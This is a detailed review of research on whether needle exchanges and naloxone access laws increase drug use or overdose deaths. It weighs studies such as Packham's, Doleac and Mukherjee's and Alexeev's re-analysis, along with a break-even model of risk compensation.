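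In New York, continuing users of needle exchanges had about 1.4 to 1.6 new HIV infections per 100 people per year, compared with 5.3 among non-users, according to figures quoted in the BC Centre for Excellence in HIV/AIDS's *HIV in a Post-Needle Exchange City*. Selection could have produced this result too, if more careful drug users were more likely to attend. None of these comparisons measured whether exchanges led people to inject more, which was most opponents' concern.

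### The Anchorage trial

Fisher, Fenaughty and colleagues (2003), in *Needle exchange and injection drug use frequency*, dealt with selection by deciding at random who could use an exchange. Between 1997 and 2000 they recruited people who injected drugs in Anchorage, Alaska, and randomly assigned 600 of them either to have access to a needle exchange or to learn how to buy syringes from pharmacies, which was legal there without a prescription. Fisher told Relias Media (*Needle exchanges do not boost drug use, study says*) that the researchers gave the pharmacy group maps of pharmacies, told them what to say and helped them keep track of which ones would sell to them.

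The two groups did not differ over time in how often they injected, or in how often their urine tested positive for amphetamine or for morphine, a sign of heroin use. Positive tests for cocaine fell more in the exchange group, but the difference was marginal. The urine tests are a useful check on what people reported. Fisher also told Relias Media that injecting had not increased at the 6, 12 or 18-month follow-ups.

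Both groups could get clean needles legally. If clean needles encourage injecting wherever they come from, both groups would have injected more, and comparing them would show no difference. Injecting did not increase over time, which is some evidence against such an effect. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because people may join a study when they are using heavily and cut down later for other reasons.

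The trial was a good test of the features that exchanges have and pharmacies lack. Exchanges give syringes away, bring drug users into contact with each other and signal some official acceptance. If any of these strongly encouraged injecting, people in the exchange group should have injected more often. The trial could have missed a small effect, particularly since 110 of the 600 participants never came back for a follow-up interview. Everyone in the trial already injected drugs, so it couldn't show whether exchanges lead other people to start.

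Trials like this are hard to justify ethically. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objected to randomised studies of needle exchange in which staff turned away anyone not assigned to the exchange and gave them a map instead. It compared such research to the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated.

### What reviews found about HIV and drug use

The evidence that needle exchanges reduce HIV transmission is fairly good. *Are needle and syringe programmes associated with a reduction in HIV transmission* (Aspinall and colleagues, 2014) combined 12 studies with at least 12,000 person-years of follow-up. People exposed to needle exchange caught HIV at 0.66 times the rate of others (confidence interval 0.43 to 1.01). In the six studies rated higher quality, the figure was 0.42 (0.22 to 0.81). Aspinall and colleagues caution that other services probably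 contributed to the reduction.

These studies counted HIV infections, so their results already include the effect of any extra injecting by people who used an exchange. They would not include infections among people who started injecting because of the exchange, but there would have to be many of these to cancel a reduction of a third or more.

Much less is known about how needle exchanges affect the amount of drug use. *Reductions in high-risk drug use behaviors among participants* (1997) found that 221 clients of the Baltimore exchange reported fewer risky injection practices over their first six months. But the study relied on self-reports and had no comparison group, and a person can stop sharing needles without injecting less.

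A Seattle study, *Reduced injection frequency and increased entry and retention in drug treatment* (2000), compared people who had once used an exchange with people who never had. The former users were more likely to report a substantial reduction in injecting. This result is hard to interpret because exchange users who quit injecting for any reason no longer need the exchange and tend to become former users, which makes it look as though the exchange helped them.

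Packham (2022), in *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction*, reports that older research generally found no increase in how much existing users took or in the number of new users. But Packham criticises the studies in two major reviews, from 1993 and 2004, for relying on small samples and self-reports, and for usually not accounting for people who dropped out. Many also compared American cities with places in Canada, Sweden or New Zealand, where drug treatment was easier to get. This research therefore gives little reason to expect a large increase in drug use, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

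### More overdose deaths after exchanges opened

Packham avoided self-reports by using death certificates and records of HIV diagnoses. There was no official directory of American exchanges, so she worked backwards from a 2017 list by searching online, contacting programmes and comparing old maps. She found 86 openings in 79 counties between 2009 and 2016. She then used difference-in-differences to compare these counties with 1,491 that had no exchange.

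HIV diagnoses fell by about 15% in her preferred analysis and by up to 18.2% in another version, although some versions showed no significant change. Opioid deaths rose by 2.1 per 100,000 people a year, or 21.6%. The standard error implies a confidence interval from about 3% to 40%.

If this estimate is right, the exchanges did more harm than good over the period. HIV diagnoses fell by about 1 per 100,000 people, so there were roughly two extra opioid deaths for each diagnosis avoided. One would also expect this kind of harm from a safeguard that protects people from infection but not from overdose.

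Packham repeated the analysis in 105 ways, varying the years, the comparison counties and the other factors she controlled for. The estimated effect was a rise in opioid deaths in all 105, and it was significant at the 5% level in 76. One of the newer methods for policies with staggered starting dates gave a rise of 17.8%. When she assigned imaginary exchange openings to randomly chosen counties, she almost never got an effect as large. Deaths from alcohol and road accidents did not rise significantly after real openings, so the counties were not simply becoming more dangerous in general.

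The estimated effect was 2.5 extra deaths per 100,000 people in rural counties and 1.4 in urban ones, a difference well within the margin of error. The effect differed much more between exchanges that opened before and after 2013, when fentanyl, a synthetic opioid up to 50 times as potent as heroin, began to spread through the American drug supply. Packham attributes only about a fifth of the increase in deaths from heroin and synthetic opioids to heroin.

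| Counties compared | Change in opioid deaths per 100,000 | Change relative to the average | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All openings, against counties without an exchange | +2.1 | +22% | At 5% |
| Openings in 2009–2012 | −1.1 | −13% | No |
| Openings in 2013–2016 | +4.2 | +37% | At 1% |
| All openings, against bordering counties | +1.8 | +15% | Only at 10% |
| All openings, against counties that already had an exchange | +1.2 | +9% | No |

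### How an exchange could increase overdoses

Packham suggests several ways that an exchange might increase overdoses. Free equipment makes injecting cheaper. Clients may meet other users there, feel less stigma and find new sources of drugs, including more potent drugs. An exchange might also attract drug users to the area or lead them to expect leniency from the police.

The first of these is unlikely to be strong, because a syringe costs much less than the heroin people inject with it. The Vancouver study gives some reason to doubt the second, since only five of its 694 participants said they had met new friends or other people at the exchange. However, an exchange in a small American town could differ from one in a neighbourhood where drug users already knew each other.

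Packham obtained records from an exchange in Portsmouth, a town in rural Ohio. In 2018 it had about 145 clients a week, most of whom lived in Portsmouth or West Portsmouth. She infers from this that exchanges do not draw many people across county lines. Visitors would have little effect on her figures anyway, because she counted deaths by where people lived.

Packham writes that only 1% of the Portsmouth clients accepted a referral to drug treatment, but her table labels the same figure as the share who were given one. If staff seldom offered referrals, the figure is weak evidence of whether clients wanted treatment. Robert Heimer, a Yale epidemiologist quoted by Relias Media, said that exchanges that can afford a counsellor bring people into treatment, and that those in Connecticut had stopped reducing drug use as they lost funding. Beyond Portsmouth, Packham found no increase in treatment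 admissions after exchanges opened in urban areas.

She also found more arrests for opioid possession and more opioid-related emergency visits, but both can rise even if drug use doesn't. Packham notes that only 6% of exchanges in a 2013 survey reported bad relations with the police, but acknowledges that exchanges may encourage clients to call for help. Her hospital data covered whole states, so they can't show whether the extra visits happened near the exchanges.

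The size of the effect is another reason for caution. An exchange mainly affects people who visit it, but the 22% rise is in all opioid deaths in the county. If visitors accounted for a third of those deaths before the exchange opened, and nobody else's behaviour changed, deaths among visitors would have to rise by about 65%. For the later openings, they would have to more than double. Fentanyl could produce an increase like that without visitors injecting twice as often, but only if the exchange somehow led them to use fentanyl they would otherwise have avoided.

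### Whether the exchanges caused the deaths

Local officials may open an exchange because a drug crisis is getting worse. In 2015, Scott County, Indiana, which had fewer than 24,000 residents, recorded 181 new HIV infections linked to the opioid epidemic. Exchanges were then illegal in Indiana, and Des Jarlais reports that the state legalised them in response. If other places opened exchanges as fentanyl arrived, deaths would have risen afterwards even if the exchanges had no effect.

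Stacey McKenna makes this criticism, among others, in her review of Packham's paper for the R Street Institute, an American think tank. She argues that fentanyl appeared at different times in different places, and that people working with drug users may have used early signs of it to press for an exchange.

Packham partly addresses this. Her preferred analysis controls for anything that affected a whole state in a given year, such as fentanyl reaching every part of Ohio at once. She also found that deaths had not been rising faster in counties about to open an exchange. But a change that affected only some counties in a state could still distort her results, and the earlier trends would not show the problem if fentanyl arrived at about the same time as the exchange. Her check on alcohol and traffic deaths doesn't help, because fentanyl would not be expected to affect either.

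Comparing each county with its neighbours is a better test, because fentanyl is likely to reach them at similar times. In this comparison, the estimate falls to 15% and is no longer significant at the 5% level. Counties that already had an exchange may also be more similar to those that opened one, and comparing against them lowers the estimate to 9%. The confidence intervals are wide enough that the true effect could still be 22%, but these comparisons are less favourable to her conclusion than the count of 76 significant results suggests. The 105 analyses also use much of the same data, so they would share any error from the timing of fentanyl's arrival.

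Packham's data for the counties where exchanges opened early run to 2016, so they include several years in which fentanyl was spreading and the exchanges were still open. If contact with other users at an exchange leads people to fentanyl, deaths should have risen in these counties too. Instead, the estimate is a 13% fall, with a confidence interval from a fall of about 33% to a rise of about 6%. This fits the theory that the later exchanges opened in response to fentanyl. However, older exchanges may have become better at preventing overdoses, or the 24 counties with early openings may have been different in some other way.

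The HIV result raises a similar doubt. McKenna thinks Packham may have underestimated the benefit, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention puts the reduction in HIV at up to 50%, but the two figures measure different things. Packham counted all HIV diagnoses in a county, and by her own account only about 10% of cases nationally come from injecting drugs. If that share applied in the counties she studied, even eliminating HIV from shared needles would reduce diagnoses by only about 10%, less than the 15% she estimates, unless it also prevented many infections through sex. Injecting may have caused a much larger share of HIV cases in some of these counties. But the counties may also have been changing in ways unrelated to their exchanges, which would affect her estimate for deaths as well.

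McKenna's other objections are weaker. She points out that the 2017 list left out exchanges that had already closed. If they closed because they were no longer needed, the exchanges left in Packham's sample would be those in the worst-hit places. But Packham found only two closures during the period in other records, too few to account for a rise of this size among 79 counties, though she may have missed others.

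McKenna also says that some exchanges had probably operated unofficially before their recorded opening dates. That would usually make an exchange's effect look smaller, because less would change at the official opening, but it would not by itself create an apparent rise in deaths.

Exchanges also differed in what they offered. *Overdose Education and Naloxone Distribution Within Syringe Service Programs* (Lambdin, Bluthenthal and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2013 survey in which only 55% of American exchanges had programmes to teach people about overdose and give out naloxone. Packham controlled for state naloxone laws but did not know which exchanges supplied the drug, so her average may be a poor guide to what happens at an exchange that gives it to everyone. A lack of naloxone would explain why an exchange failed to reduce overdose deaths, but not why deaths went up.

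Finally, McKenna faults Packham for leaving out studies in which people who used exchanges were four to five times as likely as others to enter and stay in recovery. But people who are already thinking about quitting may be more willing to go to a place with health workers. Selection could therefore explain why exchange users had more success with treatment in these studies, just as it could explain why they had more HIV in Montreal.

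Fentanyl's arrival seems more likely to explain most of the increase than people injecting more because they had clean needles. Packham's study is still the most serious evidence for an offset from needle exchange, and her critics have not shown that the true effect is zero. A proper test would require knowing when fentanyl reached each county, which exchanges gave out naloxone, and ideally how much people were injecting.

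### Later evidence from openings and closures

*All-cause mortality and overdose deaths among 4192 people who inject drugs* (Holmén, Hammarberg and Kåberg, 2026) used Swedish registers to follow clients of the Stockholm exchange over ten years. Mortality fell over that time, and opioid overdose deaths fell markedly, according to *Study finds fewer overdose deaths among needle and syringe program participants* (Medical Xpress, 2026). During the same period, the exchange began supplying clients with naloxone to take home. The study shows that overdose deaths can fall among people who use an exchange, but it can't separate the effect of clean needles from that of naloxone, or show what would have happened without either.

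Closures offer another test of the objection, because if an exchange encourages people to inject, they should inject less after it closes. In Charleston, West Virginia, the health department opened an exchange in December 2015 and suspended it in early 2018 after policy changes that would have forced it to depart from established practice. *Understanding the public health consequences of suspending a rural syringe services program* reports interviews with 27 people who injected drugs there, covering access to sterile equipment, risky ways of injecting and fear of HIV. Interviews with so few people, all after the suspension, can describe what losing the exchange was like but can't show whether drug use in the city fell.

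A study quoted in Drug War Facts' *Closure of Syringe Service Programs Increases Risk of Rebound HIV Outbreaks* simulated a rural American area that had already had an HIV outbreak. It projected that, over five years, closing the area's needle exchange would lead to 1.6 times as many new HIV infections among people who inject drugs as keeping it open.

In June 2026, researchers at the University of Colorado published a national simulation in JAMA Network Open. They modelled what would happen to about 3.7 million Americans who inject drugs if exchanges lost federal money, which the Trump administration had moved to cut off in 2025. With funding unchanged, the model projected 784,900 deaths over five years, including 226,900 from overdose, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *Federal Funding Cuts to Syringe Service Programs May Result in 40,000 Deaths* (2026). In the mildest scenario, in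 which exchanges lost 11% of their total funding for one year, it projected 1,100 extra deaths.

In the worst scenario, they lost 80% for the whole five years. *New Study Projects Thousands of Preventable Deaths* (Pieters, 2026), the university's account of the study, reports that this would lead to 39,600 extra deaths, 15,600 of them from overdose, an increase of 5% in all deaths and 6.9% in overdose deaths. The model left out the effects of HIV and hepatitis C, so the cuts could do more harm than it projected.

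Neither account mentions people injecting more or less when they lose an exchange. A simulation couldn't settle that question anyway, because people in it respond however the researchers assume they will. In this simulation, cutting exchanges deprives people of services such as naloxone and access to treatment, and more of them die. If the researchers had used Packham's estimate that exchanges raise opioid deaths by 22%, the same cuts would have reduced overdose deaths.

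## Naloxone and opioid use

Naloxone, unlike clean needles, can help someone who stops breathing after injecting an opioid, if another person is there to give it. It pushes heroin, fentanyl and other opioids off the brain receptors through which they slow breathing. Because naloxone reduces the danger most likely to frighten people away from heroin, the argument that safeguards encourage risky behaviour should apply to it more strongly than to needles.

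For a long time Americans needed a doctor's prescription to get naloxone. New Mexico passed the first naloxone access law in 2001. Some later laws protect doctors who prescribe the drug, or bystanders who give it, from lawsuits and prosecution. Others allow third-party prescriptions, which a doctor can write for a friend or relative of the person at risk, or standing orders, which let a pharmacy supply anyone who meets set criteria.

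### More emergency visits and no fewer deaths

Doleac and Mukherjee's 2018 working paper started the main dispute over these laws. They compared urban areas in states that had passed a law with those in states that had not yet done so, using data through 2015. They dated each law from when the state allowed third-party prescriptions or standing orders. The intervals below are approximate and based on their standard errors.

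| Outcome | Estimated change after the law | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opioid-related emergency visits | +15% | +2% to +29% |
| Opioid-related deaths | +1% | −8% to +10% |
| Opioid-related deaths, Midwest only | +14% | +2% to +26% |
| Opioid-related theft | +30% | 0% to +61% |
| All theft | +0.3% | −1% to +2% |

Police rarely record a theft as involving opioids, so a 30% rise in opioid-related theft would mean about five more such thefts a year in a city of a million people, out of roughly 22,000 thefts of all kinds. The interval for deaths includes a fall of up to 8%, so the finding does not rule out an effect.

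Doleac and Mukherjee used Google searches for naloxone as a proxy for access to it. Their data came from Google Trends, which scores searches on a topic in each metropolitan area from 0 to 100, where 100 is the local peak. After a naloxone law took effect, the score for naloxone rose by 7% and the score for drug rehabilitation fell by 1.4%. They took the fall, which was only marginally significant, as a sign that users had become less interested in treatment.

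They also point to Baltimore's programme, which gave out about 500 naloxone kits a year until 2014, then 2,515 in 2015 and 9,339 in 2016. But Maryland's law took effect in October 2015 and their data end that December, so most of this increase came too late to affect their results.

The estimates cannot separate extra risk-taking from continued drug use by people whom naloxone saved. These survivors probably account for little of the 15% rise in emergency visits, because in many states they would have had only a few months to overdose again before the data ended.

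Emergency visits could also rise if bystanders called for help more often. Doleac and Mukherjee reply that deaths should then have fallen. There is evidence, too, that naloxone makes people less likely to call. In a survey of drug users near Pittsburgh, which Rees and colleagues cite in a paper discussed below, people had called an ambulance in 34% of overdoses before they received naloxone and training, and 10% afterwards. This strengthens Doleac and Mukherjee's case because it suggests hospital figures may understate any increase in overdoses.

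### The Midwest and the spread of fentanyl

The working paper's most damaging claim was that naloxone laws had increased deaths in the Midwest. Doleac and Mukherjee looked at four regions, and the change in opioid deaths was statistically significant only in the Midwest. If the laws had no effect anywhere, at least one of four independent tests would still cross the usual 5% threshold about 19% of the time.

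The regional results also depend heavily on single states. Without Michigan, the estimate for the Midwest shrinks by about a third and is no longer significant. Excluding New York changes the Northeast estimate from a fall in deaths to a significant rise. The rise in emergency visits in the Midwest, which was not significant to begin with, almost disappears without Ohio.

Fentanyl deaths in the Midwest rose by an estimated 84%. Doleac and Mukherjee suggest that with naloxone available, users may have become less careful about what was in their heroin. But Ohio, Wisconsin, Minnesota and Michigan all passed their naloxone laws between March and October 2014, just as fentanyl was spreading. If fentanyl reached these states sooner than others, deaths would have risen there even if naloxone had no effect on how users behaved.

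Doleac and Mukherjee found no apparent effect of the laws on deaths from suicide, heart disease or road accidents. Neither this check nor Packham's similar one rules out a change in the drug supply.

In the West, estimated deaths fell, though not significantly. Doleac and Mukherjee note that black tar heroin, which is common there, does not mix easily with fentanyl, and suggest that this made it harder for western users to move to stronger drugs. The same fact also fits a simpler explanation, that less fentanyl reached them.

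They also found that deaths tended to fall after a law in places with many drug treatment centres and to rise in places with few. They could not rule out chance as the explanation for this difference, but their main recommendation, to expand treatment alongside naloxone, is still based on it.

Doleac and Mukherjee's *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), the version published in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, no longer has "moral hazard" in its title. Its abstract still reports more emergency visits and more opioid-related theft, but omits the Midwest finding. It also changes "no reduction" in deaths to "no net measurable reduction", which is more accurate given the confidence interval. The working paper's abstract concluded that the results were consistent with naloxone encouraging riskier behaviour. The published abstract concludes that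 naloxone has "a clear and important role in harm reduction" but may do little to reduce deaths without other measures.

R Street's *Reviewed Work* makes one of the weaker criticisms of Doleac and Mukherjee's working paper, that they did not assess autocorrelation. Autocorrelation is the tendency of a place's figures to resemble its own figures from the month before, and it can make chance patterns look significant. Doleac and Mukherjee clustered their standard errors by state, which is the usual way to allow for this.

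R Street also objects that the researchers followed each law for no more than 12 months. The objection is fair for the 21 states that acted in 2015, where they had at most ten months of data, but it can't be right for Massachusetts, whose law they date to August 2012.

### Fewer deaths in an earlier period

Three years before that version appeared, the same journal published a study with a very different result. *With a Little Help from My Friends* (Rees, Sabia and colleagues, 2019) found that naloxone access laws reduced opioid deaths by 9 to 10%. The reduction seems to come from states that passed such laws before 2011.

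| | Rees and colleagues | Doleac and Mukherjee |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths counted | By state and year | By urban county and month |
| Period | 1999–2014 | 2010–2015 |
| What counts as a law | Legal protection for bystanders or prescribers, or third-party prescriptions | Third-party prescriptions or standing orders |
| States with a law by the end | 27 and Washington, DC | 40 and Washington, DC |
| Change in opioid deaths | −9% to −10% | +1% |

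Doleac and Mukherjee argue that their monthly local data are more precise. Such data can help to separate a law's effects from those of other events in the same year, but they do not increase the number of laws to study. If a state has 20 urban counties, the new law takes effect in all of them on the same day.

The difference in period probably matters more. Rees and colleagues' 2017 working paper estimated that deaths fell by 6% one year after a law, which was not statistically significant, and by about 21% after two years or more. If the benefit takes that long to appear, Doleac and Mukherjee's data ended too early to show it in most states. If instead only the laws from before 2011 reduced deaths, the later ones may have done little, which is close to what Doleac and Mukherjee found. In either case, the two papers conflict less than their headline results suggest.

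There are also reasons to doubt the result in Rees and colleagues. Only about six states had passed a law by 2011, so anything else that lowered deaths in a few of them could explain it. It is also odd that the working paper found a clear fall only in deaths from opioids other than heroin, since heroin was involved in 82% of the overdose reversals reported in a 2014 survey of organisations that gave out naloxone. But the estimates for heroin and other opioids are imprecise enough that the true effects could be the same.

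Rees and colleagues also tested for riskier behaviour, using a national survey that asked people whether they had taken prescription painkillers for non-medical reasons. They found no significant change after naloxone laws took effect. Their estimates rule out, with 90% confidence, a rise of more than 1% among people aged 18 to 25, 8.2% among those aged 12 to 17, and 12.3% among those over 25. This is good evidence that young adults did not start misusing pills in large numbers. But the evidence doesn't cover heroin or fentanyl, and a survey about whether people use a drug can miss increased use among existing users.

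Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Overdose Reversal Drug Availability Not Linked to Rise in Teen Heroin Use* describes a study of adolescent heroin use. Naloxone laws were not associated with any change in the share of adolescents who had ever used heroin or injected drugs, and wider access to naloxone was more often associated with a decrease. Most studies of needle exchange lacked this kind of evidence about new users.

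More recent research suggests that wider naloxone access reduces deaths. NBER's *Policy Changes and Pharmaceutical Innovation Combine to Increase Naloxone Access* summarises a study in which death rates showed no clear trend before states changed their policies, then fell steadily, by about 1 per 100,000 people after two years. Pew Charitable Trusts (2025), in a brief for state policymakers, cites a reduction of about 14% and says that wider access does not increase non-medical opioid use. The claim about non-medical use is fairly well supported for painkillers, but less so for heroin and fentanyl.

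### Which laws increase the supply

Smart, Powell and colleagues, in *Investigating the complexity of naloxone distribution*, measured how much naloxone American pharmacies dispensed, whatever the customer's insurance. Laws that let people get naloxone without first seeing a doctor, through standing orders or prescriptions from pharmacists, had large effects on the amount dispensed, while laws that only reduced legal liability had small and statistically insignificant effects.

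Where pharmacists could prescribe naloxone, dispensing grew fastest in areas with a shortage of doctors. The gains there came mostly from people whose insurance left them little to pay, so price remained an obstacle for others. Even a useful law could take a long time to work, because some states needed an official to sign a standing order after the law took effect, and many pharmacists did not know they could dispense naloxone or did not stock it.

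Researchers who treat all naloxone laws alike therefore average laws that increased the supply of naloxone with laws that barely did. Rudolph and colleagues, for instance, counted a state as having a law if any one of four provisions was in force for most of the year. Doleac and Mukherjee use a narrower definition, but it includes third-party prescriptions, which still require a doctor.

Smart and colleagues' findings also make Rees and colleagues' result harder to explain. The early laws seem to account for the fall in deaths, and most of them mainly reduced liability. The 2017 working paper found a 13% fall in deaths where states had removed criminal penalties for possessing naloxone, but no clear additional benefit from standing orders.

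One possible explanation is that most naloxone came from community programmes instead of pharmacies. Drug users had told researchers that they feared arrest if police found them with naloxone, so removing the penalty might have persuaded people who already had a kit to carry it. Another is that early laws came at the same time as new programmes. New Mexico's law coincided with the country's first large take-home naloxone programme, and Massachusetts began giving out naloxone in 2006, years before the law that Doleac and Mukherjee use. A comparison based on the dates of laws may attribute the programmes' effects to the laws, or miss the programmes altogether.

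The small amount of naloxone in circulation is a problem for both sides of the debate. Before 2020, bystanders gave the drug in fewer than 5% of witnessed overdoses, according to a figure quoted in *Expanding Naloxone Accessibility* (Cai and Zychlinski, 2025). Suppose that people with naloxone at hand accounted for 5 of every 100 overdoses. For them alone to increase the total by 15%, they would have to overdose four times as often, 20 times instead of 5. Their increase could be smaller if other users also felt safer, perhaps because they had heard that the police now carried naloxone.

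A 9 to 10% fall in deaths is also hard to explain by a drug that bystanders gave in so few overdoses, unless they gave it mostly to people who would otherwise have died. Some of the fall that each study attributes to the laws may have had another cause.

### Alexeev's re-analysis

In *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, Alexeev (2026), a health economist at the University of Sydney, tried to reproduce the published results. He alleges that nobody can verify where the Google data came from, that the dates of the laws are wrong and that the statistical inference is invalid. After correcting these problems and using a different design, he found that naloxone laws did not increase emergency admissions for opioids. He concludes that no empirical evidence supports moral hazard from naloxone.

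*Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper*, an article in Filter, a magazine sympathetic to harm reduction, gives more detail. Alexeev could not reproduce the Google search trends for particular cities and states, and says Google has no data that detailed for a topic as unusual as naloxone. He found almost no opioid-related thefts in the police records for 2015. The hospital data had missing quarters for 15 states, and the figures for 10 states did not match those in the original paper.

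The complaint about dates has some independent support. Smart and colleagues write that Illinois adopted a standing-order model in 2010, but Doleac and Mukherjee date its law to September 2015. Doleac and Mukherjee got very similar results when they tried alternative dates for five states, but Illinois was not one of them. They also date New Mexico's law to 2001, whereas Smart and colleagues say that law mainly reduced liability and that the state's pharmacists gained the power to prescribe in 2014. Some of these disagreements may be about definitions, but a wrong date distorts the results by putting years with a law into the comparison group.

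Alexeev uses a triple difference, which adds another comparison to difference-in-differences. Suppose that after a naloxone law, opioid admissions rise by 20% in the state that passed it and by 10% in a state that did not. Difference-in-differences would attribute the extra 10 percentage points to the law. Suppose also that admissions for an unrelated illness rose by 12% in the first state and 2% in the second. Naloxone can't explain that gap, which is also 10 points, so something else probably raised admissions in the first state. The triple difference subtracts the second gap from the first, which gives an estimated effect of zero.

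This removes the effect of anything that changes both kinds of admission equally, such as a change in how hospitals keep records. The effect of something that changes only opioid admissions, such as fentanyl arriving in one state before another, remains unless the added comparison group is also exposed to it.

Alexeev told Filter that the result was "a very precise zero". If he is right, the 15% rise in emergency visits was an error, and the original paper loses its strongest evidence. Doleac and Mukherjee do not appear to have published a reply. A reply would be useful because some of the mismatches may come from later revisions to the data.

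Another reason for caution is that Cai and Zychlinski cite a separate 2019 study, by Abouk and colleagues, that also found a rise of about 15% in emergency visits. Even if the finding of zero is correct, it does not show that people with naloxone behave as they did before. If the laws led few people to obtain the drug, admissions would hardly change whether or not having it affected their behaviour.

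### People who have naloxone

Studies of individuals avoid that problem because researchers know who has naloxone. Their weakness is that people choose whether to get it. *Correlates of Rural Naloxone Possession Among People Who Use Drugs* is a survey of 3,008 people in rural America, 36% of whom had naloxone. Those who had it had used opioids on an average of 19.6 of the past 30 days, compared with 13.5 days for the others. People who use opioids most days have the most reason to get naloxone, so this difference may not mean that having it leads to riskier behaviour.

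Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues (2023), in *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training*, dealt with this by comparing people with themselves. They used a long-running Melbourne study that interviews people who inject drugs about once a year. From 2017 the interviewers asked whether participants had been trained to respond to an overdose and given a supply of naloxone as part of the training. They compared 189 people's interviews before the training with the first one after it.

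After adjustment for changes in housing, income, drug treatment and other circumstances, participants injected opioids 0.95 times as often as before (confidence interval 0.74 to 1.23). They also showed no significant change in how often they injected drugs of any kind, took benzodiazepines, which make an opioid overdose more likely, or used drugs alone.

The interval includes a 23% increase in injecting. By the break-even formula, that increase would raise total deaths only if naloxone cut the risk of death per injection by less than 19%. The participants used drugs alone a little under 40% of the time, when naloxone could seldom help them. If it prevented even a third of the deaths on the other occasions, it would cut the overall risk by about 20%. The study therefore suggests that a net increase in deaths is unlikely for people like these, though it can't rule out that extra injecting offsets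 a fairly large part of naloxone's benefit.

Obiozor (2026), in *Does Take-Home Naloxone Lead to Riskier Drug Use?*, warns about the study's "notable dropout rate" because it analysed only 189 of its 1,328 participants. Most of the others had not dropped out. When the naloxone questions began, 965 people were still giving interviews, and 390 of them reported naloxone training. The analysis excluded 188 of these 390 because they had been trained before joining the study and so had no earlier interview to compare, and another 13 because they lacked usable data.

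The more worrying dropouts are people who received naloxone and never gave another interview. If some of them began taking more risks and then died or lost touch with the researchers, the study would have missed cases it was meant to detect.

Another weakness is that the analysis covers how often people injected but not how much they took or how strong it was, and a person could switch to riskier doses without injecting more often. Colledge-Frisby and colleagues also adjusted for recent overdoses. If naloxone had made people reckless, they would have overdosed more, so the adjustment could hide part of the effect. However, the unadjusted ratio for opioid injecting was 1.03, which is also close to no change.

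*Higher levels of naloxone protection are associated with lower risk-taking* (Elliott, Harris and colleagues, 2026) followed 422 people in New York who used opioids without a prescription, surveying them monthly for up to two years. Participants counted as protected only when both naloxone and another person who could give it were present. This is a better measure than owning a kit, since a person who has overdosed can't treat themselves. People who were protected at least 75% of the time reported fewer risky behaviours and fewer overdoses.

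This is the opposite of what risk compensation predicts, but it doesn't show that naloxone makes people careful. Someone who arranges to have naloxone and a companion nearby is probably cautious in other ways. *Syringe Service Program Utilization, Behavioral, and Experiential Factors*, another study of opioid users in New York, found that people who had recently used a needle exchange had almost twice as much naloxone protection as others. But protection was also higher among people who had overdosed before and among those who combined opioids with cocaine or amphetamines. Self-selection can therefore make naloxone look better or worse than it is, depending on which of these groups a study recruits.

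People may also act differently from how they say they will. Veeva's *overdose risk management and naloxone*, a registry entry for a planned study, cites a 2003 survey in San Francisco in which 35% of drug users said they intended to use more heroin than usual after getting naloxone. Colledge-Frisby and colleagues cite a review of five studies that measured heroin use after people received naloxone. None found an increase and some found a modest decrease, though few of the five controlled for other influences.

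### Withdrawal after a rescue

Naloxone is unpleasant, which may be one reason why so few people act on such intentions. In people dependent on opioids, it causes withdrawal within minutes, with symptoms such as sweating, nausea and vomiting. It also ends the high that they paid for. Wearing a seat belt is only a slight inconvenience, but a drug user who relies on naloxone expects to feel very ill each time it works. Withdrawal may therefore encourage caution in the same way as an insurance deductible, the part of a loss that customers must pay themselves.

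The interviews in *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd*, whose title refers to a common brand of naloxone, support this. The researchers interviewed ten emergency department patients, eight of whom had received naloxone at some point. The patients accepted the drug and were willing to use it on others, but said that having it around did not lead them to take more opioids. If anything, they were more cautious because they feared the withdrawal it can cause. The sample is very small, however, and patients may not want to tell hospital researchers that naloxone has made them reckless.

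Some people probably do take more risks when naloxone is available, even though studies of larger groups haven't found an increase on average. Colledge-Frisby and colleagues cite interviews with people in residential drug treatment in the US, some of whom said they or their friends used drugs in riskier ways once naloxone was available, including injecting heroin laced with fentanyl. Cai and Zychlinski quote the psychiatrist Sally Satel, who wrote that patients occasionally told her naloxone had served as "insurance against overdose".

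Withdrawal can also be dangerous because a person who wakes up feeling terrible may want to take more opioids straight away. If they do, the naloxone can wear off while the drugs are still in their body, and they may overdose again. This is a reason to stay with someone after reviving them. It could also lead to repeat overdoses among people whom naloxone would never have encouraged to take extra risks.

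### When wider access could backfire

Cai and Zychlinski, of the Technion in Israel, built a mathematical model to work out how much risk-taking it would take for naloxone to increase deaths. In the simpler version, people with an opioid disorder overdose at a rate *χ* per year. An overdose kills with probability *δ*ₕ if there is no naloxone at hand and with the lower probability *δ*ₗ if there is. People who have naloxone overdose more often, by an amount *Δ*. If a share *θ* of users have naloxone, the yearly death rate among users is

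*θ*(*χ* + *Δ*)*δ*ₗ + (1 − *θ*)*χδ*ₕ

Giving naloxone to more people raises this rate only if

*Δ* / *χ* > (*δ*ₕ − *δ*ₗ) / *δ*ₗ

This is the break-even formula from the start in different symbols, with *Δ*/*χ* as the rise in activity. In this version, the best policy below the threshold is to give naloxone to everyone, and above it to have no public distribution and leave the drug to doctors.

For the US, Cai and Zychlinski assume that an overdose is fatal 89% of the time without naloxone and 12.5% of the time with it. The threshold is then 6.14, so people with naloxone would have to overdose about seven times as often as before to reach it. They take the actual increase to be 15%, based on the studies of emergency visits. Full access therefore comes out best by a wide margin, and would also do so if Alexeev is right that the increase is zero.

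The 89% is far too high. It is partly based on assuming that everyone who overdoses without a witness dies, but in the Melbourne study 129 of the 189 people had survived an overdose and reported it in an interview. This error matters less than it might seem, because the threshold depends only on the proportion of deaths that naloxone prevents. A 15% increase in overdoses would cancel the benefit only if naloxone prevented no more than 13% of the deaths among people who had it.

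A second version of the model lets drug use spread from person to person. Here, wider access can increase deaths even if nobody takes more risks, because the people naloxone saves may introduce others to opioids. This happens only if drug use spreads quickly compared with the rate at which users quit or die of other causes, and if overdoses are frequent or naloxone often fails. In some cases a modest increase in access raises deaths while a large one lowers them, so a gradual expansion could be the worst choice.

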